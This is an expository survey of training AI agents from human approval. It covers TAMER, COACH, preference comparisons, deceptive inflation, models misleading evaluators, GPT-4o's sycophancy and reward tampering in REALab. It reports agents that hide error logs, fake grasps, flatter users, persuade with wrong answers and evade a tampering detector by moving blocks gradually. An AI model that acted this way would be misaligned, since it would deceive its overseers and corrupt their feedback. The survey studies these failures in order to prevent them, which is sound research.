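This update has the same form as the approval update that Uesato and colleagues start from. Any positive feedback, however small, makes the action more likely. The policy provably reaches a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage on average. A trainer can only estimate the advantage, because they have to infer the agent's current policy from its actions.

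A trainer who raises their standards, or who praises less as the agent improves, can make a TAMER agent forget what it has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still near a ball, and they also taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward.

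Suppose TAMER predicted feedback of 8 for staying and 5 for driving. If staying then receives a reward of 1, a step size of 0.5 lowers its prediction to 8 + 0.5 × (1 − 8) = 4.5, which is below the 5 for driving. Under COACH, the same reward would have made staying more likely.

With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following the ball or backing away from it, in less than two minutes each, including the time spent checking that they worked. It learned only the three simplest with TAMER. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to exploit COACH's design, so the comparison doesn't show how well an ordinary user would do.

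Another algorithm with the same acronym, Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar's COACH (COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans), learns from corrections. The person tells the agent to increase or decrease its current action, for example to steer further left. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes how COACH learns a policy and a model of the person's corrections together, and uses the model to set the size of each change. A correction gives the direction in which to change the action, whereas approval only rates the action and a demonstration provides the action itself.

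### Matching late feedback to an action

People take time to react, so a fast agent will have taken another action before their feedback arrives. TAMER therefore spreads each signal over recent actions, according to how likely the trainer was to have meant each one.

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced TAMER's weighted sum with a neural network that reads the game screen. They trained it to reduce

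loss = w · (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where w is the probability that feedback h was about that action. They assumed that a delay of anything from 0.2 to 4 seconds was equally likely. An action that lasted from three seconds to two seconds before the key press therefore gets a weight of 1/3.8, or about 0.26, and an action that ended ten seconds earlier gets none. In their test game, an action lasted only a twentieth of a second, so one key press could apply to about 76 actions.

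Nine people each played two games of Atari bowling, practised training an agent for 10 minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes, usually giving about 1,000 feedback signals. After 7 minutes, the agents' average score passed that of the trainers. After 15 minutes, it passed that of a professional game tester, and six of the nine agents were better than their trainers. Leading deep reinforcement-learning methods of the time had scored between 35 and 70 out of 270 after days of training. The original TAMER, given the same screen images, learned nothing useful in 15 minutes.

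Bowling is much easier to judge than to play, which helps explain why people could train agents that played it better than they did. Deep TAMER also had a head start because part of its network had already learned to compress the game's images from random play. It updated from stored feedback every 10 steps, while people gave new feedback about every 25 steps.

The trainers usually waited to see how many pins fell, so their feedback came two to four seconds after the throw. A version of Deep TAMER designed for faster reactions did worse. The trainers could judge each throw by its result because the result arrived within seconds. A person who approves a change to a company's database may not learn its effects for weeks, so they have to predict them when deciding.

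COACH shifts the feedback back by a fixed number of steps and keeps a fading record, e, of what the agent has done:

e ← λe + ∇ log π(a | s)

θ ← θ + α · f · e

The robot acted about 30 times a second, and feedback applied to the action it had taken six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier. For ordinary praise and criticism, the researchers set λ to 0.95, so the record of an action faded by half in under half a second. A separate button for strong praise used λ = 0.9999, so the record took almost four minutes to fade by half. This let the trainer reward a whole journey. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressed the strong-praise button. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

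The delay has to suit the task and the trainer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which adapts COACH to deep networks, found that a delay of just over a second worked for its trainers.

The meaning of the feedback also matters. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH can behave sub-optimally with three kinds of feedback, including the advantage feedback it was designed for. The paper proves that a variant, E-COACH, converges with all three.

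### Agents that circle for praise

People praise more than they criticise, even when an agent does badly. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) found that 45 of 46 trainers in earlier Tetris and Mountain Car experiments gave more positive feedback than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive feedback even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

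This generosity can ruin the training of an agent that adds up future feedback. Suppose an agent is one step from its goal, and that step earns 1 point and ends the task. The agent could instead walk in a circle that earns an average of 0.5 points a step, worth 0.5 / (1 − γ) in total.

| Discount factor γ | Value of finishing | Value of circling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 5 |
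| 0.99 | 1 | 50 |

A myopic agent finishes the task, but with γ = 0.99 the trainer would have to give more than 50 points for the last step to make finishing worth more than repeating the loop. With γ = 1, no finite reward would be enough. Knox and Stone call a loop with net positive reward a positive circuit.

The first test of this used models of the feedback that 19 people had given TAMER agents in Mountain Car. By the end of training, agents that maximised the undiscounted sum of predicted feedback never reached the goal under any of the 19 models, and agents that used γ = 0.99 never reached it under 18 of them. The agents collected more predicted praise as they got worse at the task. But the people had been training a myopic agent, and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one.

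In the next experiment, 42 people each trained a simulated robot live in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Each robot used one of five discount factors (γ). Success fell as γ rose, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was far too large to attribute to chance. Some trainers noticed that praise wasn't working, and with γ at 0.99 or 1 most of them gave more criticism than praise. Even so, 35 of the 42 learned feedback models contained at least one positive circuit.

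Knox and Stone then removed the penalty for finishing. When the agent reached the goal, they moved it back to the start and let it keep collecting feedback, so that finishing led to more praise. Agents with discount factors from 0 to 0.99 now did about equally well.

The far-sighted agents had also learned more about the goal. Of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from each of ten cells off the usual route. When the researchers blocked that route, nine of the 19 found another way, while none of the agents with γ at 0 or 0.7 did. Myopic learning avoids circling for praise, but the agent learns what to do in each place without learning the purpose of its actions, so the trainer has to give new feedback when circumstances change.

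Part of the problem returned in a further experiment with γ = 0.99, when some agents planned with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which examines places near the agent more often than distant ones. These agents typically needed 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for agents that updated their estimates for the whole maze. Knox and Stone suspect that generous feedback made familiar places look good, while places the search had never examined kept their initial value of zero. The agent then stayed near the start, so the trainer had no chance to praise anything closer to the goal.

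An agent that does office work could face a similar incentive. If training maximised the number of steps its user approved, the agent would score higher by splitting a job into many small steps the user is likely to approve than by finishing it.

### Learning from comparisons of clips

Live feedback works when an agent can learn a task in minutes. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach tasks that take far more experience than anyone could watch. Their method runs three processes at once:

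1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains it to maximise the sum of predicted rewards.
2. A program picks pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. A person says which is better, or that they are equally good or impossible to compare.
3. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and its scores replace the old ones in the agent's training.

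The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which WebGPT later used for whole answers. Here the model scores each step, and a clip's score is the sum of its steps' scores. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that one careless choice between two very different clips wouldn't distort the scores.

Each comparison of clips took people three to five seconds on average, so the 700 comparisons used for a simulated robotics task took roughly 45 minutes. Across the experiments with human feedback, a task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behavior that is hard to write a reward for by hand.

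According to Warnell and colleagues, an agent trained with this method goes through around 10 million steps. At the speed of their bowling game, a person would need about 139 hours to watch that many steps, and would give 400,000 signals at their trainers' rate. The method uses computing time instead of a person's time, because the agent has to practise in a simulator. Deep TAMER needs no simulator while a person is training it, which matters for physical robots.

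Comparisons also remove the bias towards praise, since a person who prefers one clip can't rate the other just as highly. But they depend only on differences between scores, so adding a point to every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length. In a task that ends at a goal, that extra point could let the agent gain reward by repeating a loop of actions instead of finishing. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards so that they averaged zero.

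Unlike TAMER, this method needs a far-sighted learner. A clip shows only a second or two, so the person mostly judges what has already happened, and the agent has to work out which actions lead to more of what the person prefers. The comparisons must also cover the agent's current behavior. The researchers found that collecting them throughout training stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Similarly, Bakshi and Bose's robot improved when half of the labels came from the planner's own attempts. New comparisons don't help if the clips are misleading, as when a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping an object.

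### What permission clicks could teach

Coding agents already collect far more approvals than any of these researchers did, because users answer permission prompts all day. If a developer trained an agent on those answers using policy shaping, with C set at 80%, the agent would treat a command as 98.5% likely to be good after three approvals in a row. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86.4% of plainly dangerous commands. At that rate, 64% of such commands would get three approvals in a row if the answers were independent.

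A better formula would give approvals and refusals different weights. Suppose users approve 97% of good commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that a command is good by only 0.97/0.864, or about 1.12, so three approvals raise a 50% chance to 59%. A refusal divides the odds by 0.136/0.03, or about 4.5, so it takes about 13 approvals to cancel one refusal.

Silence is even harder to interpret. TAMER learns nothing from it, but CowPilot counts it as approval. An agent trained on such approvals would learn as much from the silence of users who weren't watching as from the silence of those who were.

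## Approvers who cannot see or judge what the agent did

People can approve the wrong thing even when they review carefully. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case, in which a simulated robot was supposed to learn to grasp an object from people's comparisons of short clips. Instead, it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object. This looked like a grasp from the camera's angle, so the people comparing clips approved of it.

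This differs from overoptimisation, in which the approval model is wrong about what people would approve. Here the robot would fail even if the model predicted people's approval perfectly, because people misjudged where the hand was. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that people could judge depth. This worked because someone had noticed the error and one extra visual cue was enough to correct it.

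### Raters who see only the log

Raters miss much more of what an agent does on a computer than of what a robot hand does, and often no camera trick is involved. The agent may read pages the rater never opens and run commands whose output nobody reads. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when people rate such an agent on partial information in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that taught the robot its backflip.

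Let G be the true return of a trajectory, and let G_obs be the return a rater expects after seeing only part of it. Two errors are possible:

overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Standard RLHF assumes that raters saw everything, so with enough comparisons it trains the agent to maximise the average of G_obs. Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong by comparing the agent with the truly best policy. An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if raters overestimate it more than they would the best policy and it looks better to them. It shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it less than they would the best policy, but its true return is lower. In the second case, the agent has given up too much true return to show raters that it is doing well.

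They prove that, when each state always looks the same to the rater, an agent that RLHF steers away from the best policy must do at least one of these. The reason is short. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If the agent looks better than the best policy but is really worse, then either the overestimation has grown or the underestimation has shrunk.

The paper's main example is an agent that installs software for a graphics chip, first the drivers and then a package called CUDA. The rater sees only a log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it with a setting that discards error messages. Working drivers earn 1 point and a working CUDA installation earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, or 6 if the agent hides the failure.

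If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. Suppose the installation succeeds 50% of the time and the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50%. A log that omits CUDA then looks worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 points, while a visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the error makes a failure look two points better. In a second case, the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that a log that omits CUDA means a hidden failure.

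| Action after installing the drivers | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, deceptive inflation, the agent learns to hide its errors. In the second, overjustification, it should stop, but stopping looks suspicious, so it attempts an installation that will probably fail and logs the failure to show that it has nothing to hide.

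Making the rater more suspicious helps only up to a point. With these values, the agent no longer hides errors once the rater is more than five-sixths sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. But if the installation succeeds less than a third of the time, the best action is to stop without attempting it, and no level of suspicion will teach the agent to do that. This is because stopping always leaves a silent log, while trying and hiding any errors leaves a silent log only when the installation fails and a visible success otherwise, so trying always looks better to the rater.

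Lang and colleagues also show that the gap would disappear if raters knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, because they would know how much to discount a silent log. But real raters judge an agent whose behavior changes during training. The model also idealizes raters by assuming that they compute expected values and give unlimited feedback. It further assumes that the agent can't directly change what raters see, which is part of the separate problem of agents influencing their own approval.

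### What a developer can recover

One problem is that standard RLHF treats a rating of the log as a rating of what happened. A developer who knows what each rater saw and believed as a result can instead represent those beliefs as a matrix B, with a row for each possible log and a column for each trajectory that might have produced it. If G is the vector of trajectory returns, the rater's choices depend only on B·G, the expected return for each log.

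So the feedback can't distinguish G from G + G′ if B·G′ = 0, meaning that G′ averages to zero under the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback determines G up to a constant, which affects no decision, and any such G′ that can arise from rewards for individual states.

The CUDA example has this problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the feedback shows only that a success is worth 10 points on average. That average fits the true values, 10 in both cases, but it fits equally well with 0 for a success with normal logging and 20 for one with error messages switched off. An agent that learned the second pair of values would hide its errors, even though the developer had modelled the rater correctly and collected unlimited data.

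In a similar example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message, so a trusting rater may credit an agent with installing NumPy when it never tried. In this example, the feedback does determine every trajectory's return, because the returns of the ambiguous trajectories can be calculated from those of the others.

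Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated raters, using two settings of each. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four. Training that accounted for what the rater could see found it in three, though one of those was luck because the feedback did not determine which policy was best. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors.

They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small mistake in the assumed beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred returns. But a developer would still have to estimate what each rater infers from a log that may run to thousands of lines. People don't form beliefs about every file and process on a computer, so the researchers suggest modelling only raters' expectations about the features that matter. Showing the rater more is usually simpler. In the CUDA example, a record of the commands would reveal which setting the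 agent had used.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

A complete record doesn't help a rater who has no time to read it or can't judge it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on approval makes this problem worse. They trained two language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and asked people to judge the models' answers before and after training.

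One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

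For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For the programs, they used an automatic reward in place of human evaluators. Any program that passed the two simplest tests received it, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

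| Training | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more accurate. Evaluators kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The trained model invented more plausible evidence and kept its arguments consistent. Its faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

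A later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, undermines much of this. They inspected the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models had never seen the passages. Because the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could reward little except persuasive argument. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

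Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general reward model experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they put the truncation back, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or their other changes also mattered. They didn't repeat the human study or the other two experiments. In the programming task, training had cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. They would still be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect there.

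Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They argue that many developers truncate text, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who lack the time to check a long source. The second argument is partly convincing, because the passages average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, and the evaluators had three minutes. But a hurried reader can still look up a quotation in the passage, which a reward model without the passage can't do.

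The 2024 experiment is therefore best read as evidence about an extreme case, in which the agent can't succeed honestly and the approver can't check its work. When both had the information they needed, the agent could earn approval more easily by being right than by being persuasive. The experiment's figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary training misleads people.

Later experiments also produced mixed results. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a simulated shop, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models directly to persuade and found that their fabrications became easier to spot as training went on. However, that test used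 models to spot the fabrications. The trained models also became worse at recognising fabrications themselves, so a developer who used the trained model to check its own claims would have caught fewer of them.

### AI critics for human raters

Another model can help raters find errors they would miss alone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to critique code. For code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred these critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless". But they sometimes invented bugs, which could lead a rater to reject good code. Reviewers who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, with fewer invented ones.

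A more recent paper, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), tested how well people review default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant doesn't respond. People reviewing these cases alone did worse than the AI assistant on every legal requirement. With its help, they caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones.

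An average gain in accuracy can hide how well people do when the assistant is wrong, and those cases matter most for approval. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reported results separately for when the model was right and when it was wrong, using 122 items on which the model had low confidence. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they could barely tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

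Giving people less assistance may help them judge more accurately. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check facts. When the model was right, people who saw search results and the evidence it had selected, but not its verdict, were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the model was wrong, this help did not change their accuracy. Fuller assistance raised accuracy more when the model was right but lowered it when the model was wrong, so overall it brought no improvement. This result fits what Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspected about the green check marks in their display.

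Both experiments used answers the model was unsure about. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that a system that sends people only its low-confidence answers may never show them its confident mistakes, and recommends testing assistance on those mistakes. It also found that spending much more time didn't consistently make people more accurate.

Training can also make a critic less helpful. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, and raters with a critic catch 90 of them. If training removes only those 90, the agent is much better, but the raters catch none of the remaining ten. If one of those ten makes the agent's work look better than it is, that mistake will also earn approval, so training may make it more common. A critic's catch rate on an untrained agent therefore poorly predicts its catch rate after training.

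Another approach splits a judgement that is too hard into smaller ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that this assumes one person can judge each part correctly, when experts will still disagree about some parts. For example, reviewing a deletion one branch at a time makes each question shorter, but someone still has to decide whether an unfinished experiment is worth keeping. The paper adds that combining results as if they were independent produces overconfidence when they share an uncertainty. For instance, ten reassuring answers should add little confidence if the same critic supplied the evidence for all of them.

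### Flattery that users rated highly

Chatbot users can see the whole reply and know better than any hired rater whether they liked it, but they can like a reply without benefiting from it. OpenAI found this in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can favour agreeable replies. The other changes included better use of users' stored details and fresher data. In its early assessment, the company believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The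 ratings therefore probably contributed to the flattery, but this account can't establish how much.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it decided to launch based on the users' response. The update reached users on April 24 and 25. On Sunday, April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

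The trial with users was a weak check on training that had used their ratings, because both measured much the same thing. If people enjoy flattery, it raises the ratings in both. The expert testers applied a different standard, so their doubts added information that the trial couldn't provide. OpenAI later called the decision to launch wrong, added tests for flattery, and committed to blocking releases for such behaviour even when other metrics are good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

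### Judging with simulated hindsight

A user who rates advice straight after receiving it has to guess how things will turn out, and the advice itself can influence the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters the consequences first. Real consequences can be slow or harmful, and rewarding them brings risks of its own, so the method simulates them:

1. A customer, real or simulated, talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, such as buying a television.
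2. A separate simulation, which doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, shows how the decision turns out.
3. The rater scores the conversation in the light of that outcome.

Under this method, a false promise can change what a rater expects but not the simulated outcome. The simulation can be inaccurate without rewarding the chatbot for lying, because a lie wouldn't shift the error in the chatbot's favour.

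The researchers tested this in a simulated shop with three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer couldn't. The true score was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase didn't meet their requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A large language model played both customer and rater during training. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the true score fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and the true score rose together.

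They then assigned requirements to 200 people and had each person use one of two finished chatbots. Participants rated the service, and buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
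| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. An average true score of −0.16 means that customers would have done better to buy nothing. The study didn't include a chatbot without either kind of training, so its results don't show how much of the difference came from the harm of immediate ratings and how much from the benefit of hindsight. In the simulations, though, training on immediate ratings did make the chatbot worse than it had been at the start.

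The shop suits this method unusually well because a table of features shows whether a purchase was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages. A simulation can also leave out the fact the approver most needs. For the request to clean up old branches, it could show the programmer a server with thirty fewer branches. Unless it also included who was still using the deleted branches, the programmer would approve the deletion in hindsight too.

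## Agents that influence their own approval

In the shop experiment by Liang and colleagues, nothing the chatbot said could change the simulated outcome that the rater saw. Most feedback lacks this protection. Suppose training rewards a personal assistant for the satisfaction its user reports. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *REALab* that the assistant could gain by getting its user hooked on addictive games, because the user's preferences would then be easier to predict and satisfy. It could also persuade the user to distrust sources that criticise the assistant. The assistant could learn to do this without planning it, because if it happens to recommend such a game during training and higher ratings follow, the learning algorithm makes similar recommendations more likely.

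An agent tampers when it interferes with the process that produces or reports its feedback. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish between changing how a reward is computed and changing the information used to compute it. An assistant that changes its user's tastes alters the computation, while the robot hand that blocked the camera altered the information. They don't count gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw that already exists, as tampering. Flattering a user who enjoys flattery is gaming, while making the user crave it is tampering, although the two are often hard to tell apart.

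### Scoring an action other than the one taken

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule for how actions change the state. It assumes that rewards reach the agent unaltered. Kumar and colleagues drop this assumption in what they call a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. At each step:

1. The agent takes an action a in state s, which leads to a new state s′.
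2. It also submits a query k, which can ask the user about any possible action.
3. The user's true feedback is δ(s, k).
4. The agent receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is the corruption function.

The corruption depends on s′, so the agent's action can alter the feedback it receives. For the personal assistant, the state includes the user's mood and beliefs. The designers want the assistant to satisfy the preferences the user would have had without manipulation, but it only observes what the user reports.

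In ordinary approval training, the query is always about the action the agent has just taken (k = a). An action that inflates every score therefore inflates its own. Uesato and colleagues remove this link with decoupled approval, in which the agent draws a and k independently from the same policy. It carries out a, but the score changes only the probability of k:

θ ← θ + α · d̃ · ∇ log π(k | s)

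where d̃ is the feedback received. For example, the branch-cleaning agent might list the branches while asking whether the programmer would approve of deleting those on the server. The answer makes deletion more or less likely in future and leaves the probability of listing to adjust around it.

### Why the corruption cancels

No algorithm can learn under every kind of corruption. If the agent's actions set every score to the same number, for instance, the scores contain no information. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that corruption adds the same amount to the score of every query, so that c(s′, k, d) = d + c(s′). The average update is then the average of

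(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) · ∇ log π(k | s)

This splits into two parts. The first, the average of δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s), is the update that uncorrupted approval would give. The second is the average of c(s′) · ∇ log π(k | s). Since s′ depends on a but not on k, and the agent drew the two independently, this equals the average of c(s′) multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k | s). The latter is

Σ π(k | s) · ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

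because the probabilities of all the queries always sum to 1. The corruption therefore cancels on average, however large it is. If k were always equal to a, the second part would not split in this way, and the corruption would remain.

Suppose an agent can work, which has a true approval of 1, or press a button, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next score. It currently does each half the time. Let θ be the log-odds of pressing, so ∇ log π is 0.5 for pressing and −0.5 for working. In the table, a positive push makes pressing more likely.

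| Training | Action taken | Action scored | Score | Push towards pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |
| Ordinary | Press | Press | 10 | +5 |
| Decoupled | Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |
| Decoupled | Work | Press | 0 | 0 |
| Decoupled | Press | Work | 11 | −5.5 |
| Decoupled | Press | Press | 10 | +5 |

The average push is +2.25 under ordinary training, so the agent learns to press the button. Under decoupled training it is −0.25, exactly what it would be if the button did nothing. But the individual pushes vary far more than they would without the button, so in this example, estimating the average with the same precision takes about 220 times as many samples.

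Uesato and colleagues ran a similar two-action problem 100 times. Decoupled training favoured the right action at least 80% of the time in 95 of the runs, while ordinary approval training did so in none. They also compared the methods in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions. Decoupled training achieved at least 80% of the approver's own return in all of them, compared with 35% for ordinary approval training.

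Independent sampling was not enough for Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the approval for each action. The policy changes during training, and when it favours the button, the agent both presses the button more and asks about it more. High scores therefore become associated with questions about the button. The researchers corrected this by making updates smaller for questions the agent was more likely to ask. With the correction, Q-learning learned the right action in 98% of runs, compared with 15% without it.

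### Asking before acting

A simpler way to block the same incentive is to have the agent describe each action and carry it out only after a person has scored it. Carrying out the action can't change a score that already exists. An earlier action might have influenced the person, but myopic training gives that action no credit for later scores. The person can also refuse an action, as with a permission prompt.

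The drawback is that the agent has to wait at every step. With decoupled approval, the agent can keep working and the person can score a day's queries in the evening, but the number of judgements doesn't fall. Uesato and colleagues trained their agents for roughly 100 million steps. At eight seconds a judgement, a person would need about 25 years to score them all. They used a neural network as the approver instead.

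Decoupled approval also removes the person's veto, since the agent carries out actions nobody has reviewed. Scoring may be harder too, because the person often has to imagine the effects of an action the agent never took.

However, a person can disapprove of tampering without recognising it as tampering. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah considers an assistant that could rewrite the file containing its user's satisfaction ratings. If the assistant asks about rewriting the file, the user only needs to see that this wouldn't help with any task, not that it would corrupt the assistant's training.

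### Apples and movable scores

Kumar and colleagues built a simulated 3D world, REALab, in which agents can physically tamper with their feedback. The distance between two blocks represents the current score. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts every reading for the rest of the attempt.

Uesato and colleagues trained agents to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 but ended the attempt. The approver was a network that had learned the task from true rewards and was not designed to discourage tampering. The researchers counted an attempt as tampering if the observed score ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

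| Training method | Attempts with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

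The last row is a baseline for accidental tampering, since that agent gained nothing by moving the blocks. Decoupled policy-gradient training matched that baseline, but most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from using approval and optimising it myopically, before decoupling was added. Agents trained on ordinary approval gathered apples until they came close to a block, then picked it up or threw it, but they had no incentive to go looking for one.

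With policy gradients, decoupling cut tampering by two thirds but barely changed the return. These figures are averages of only two training runs per method. In a second task, the approver had learned to avoid tampering, and all the approval-trained agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of attempts, with or without decoupling.

The penalty failed, although the detector had caught every attempt with tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent trained against the detector learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of attempts. Much the same happened with the Blocker in Road Runner.

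Tampering is easier to avoid in REALab than it is for a personal assistant. An agent can collect apples without knowing that the blocks exist, whereas an assistant has to talk to the person who rates it. Learning to predict that person's reactions would help the assistant manipulate them as well as help them. Shah adds that REALab undoes any tampering at the end of each attempt at the task. Decoupling stops training from reinforcing a tampering action, but the agent may still try one while exploring. That is tolerable if each action does little damage, but if a single action permanently rewrites the program that computes the feedback, the agent may never learn the right policy.

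### Corruption that favours one action

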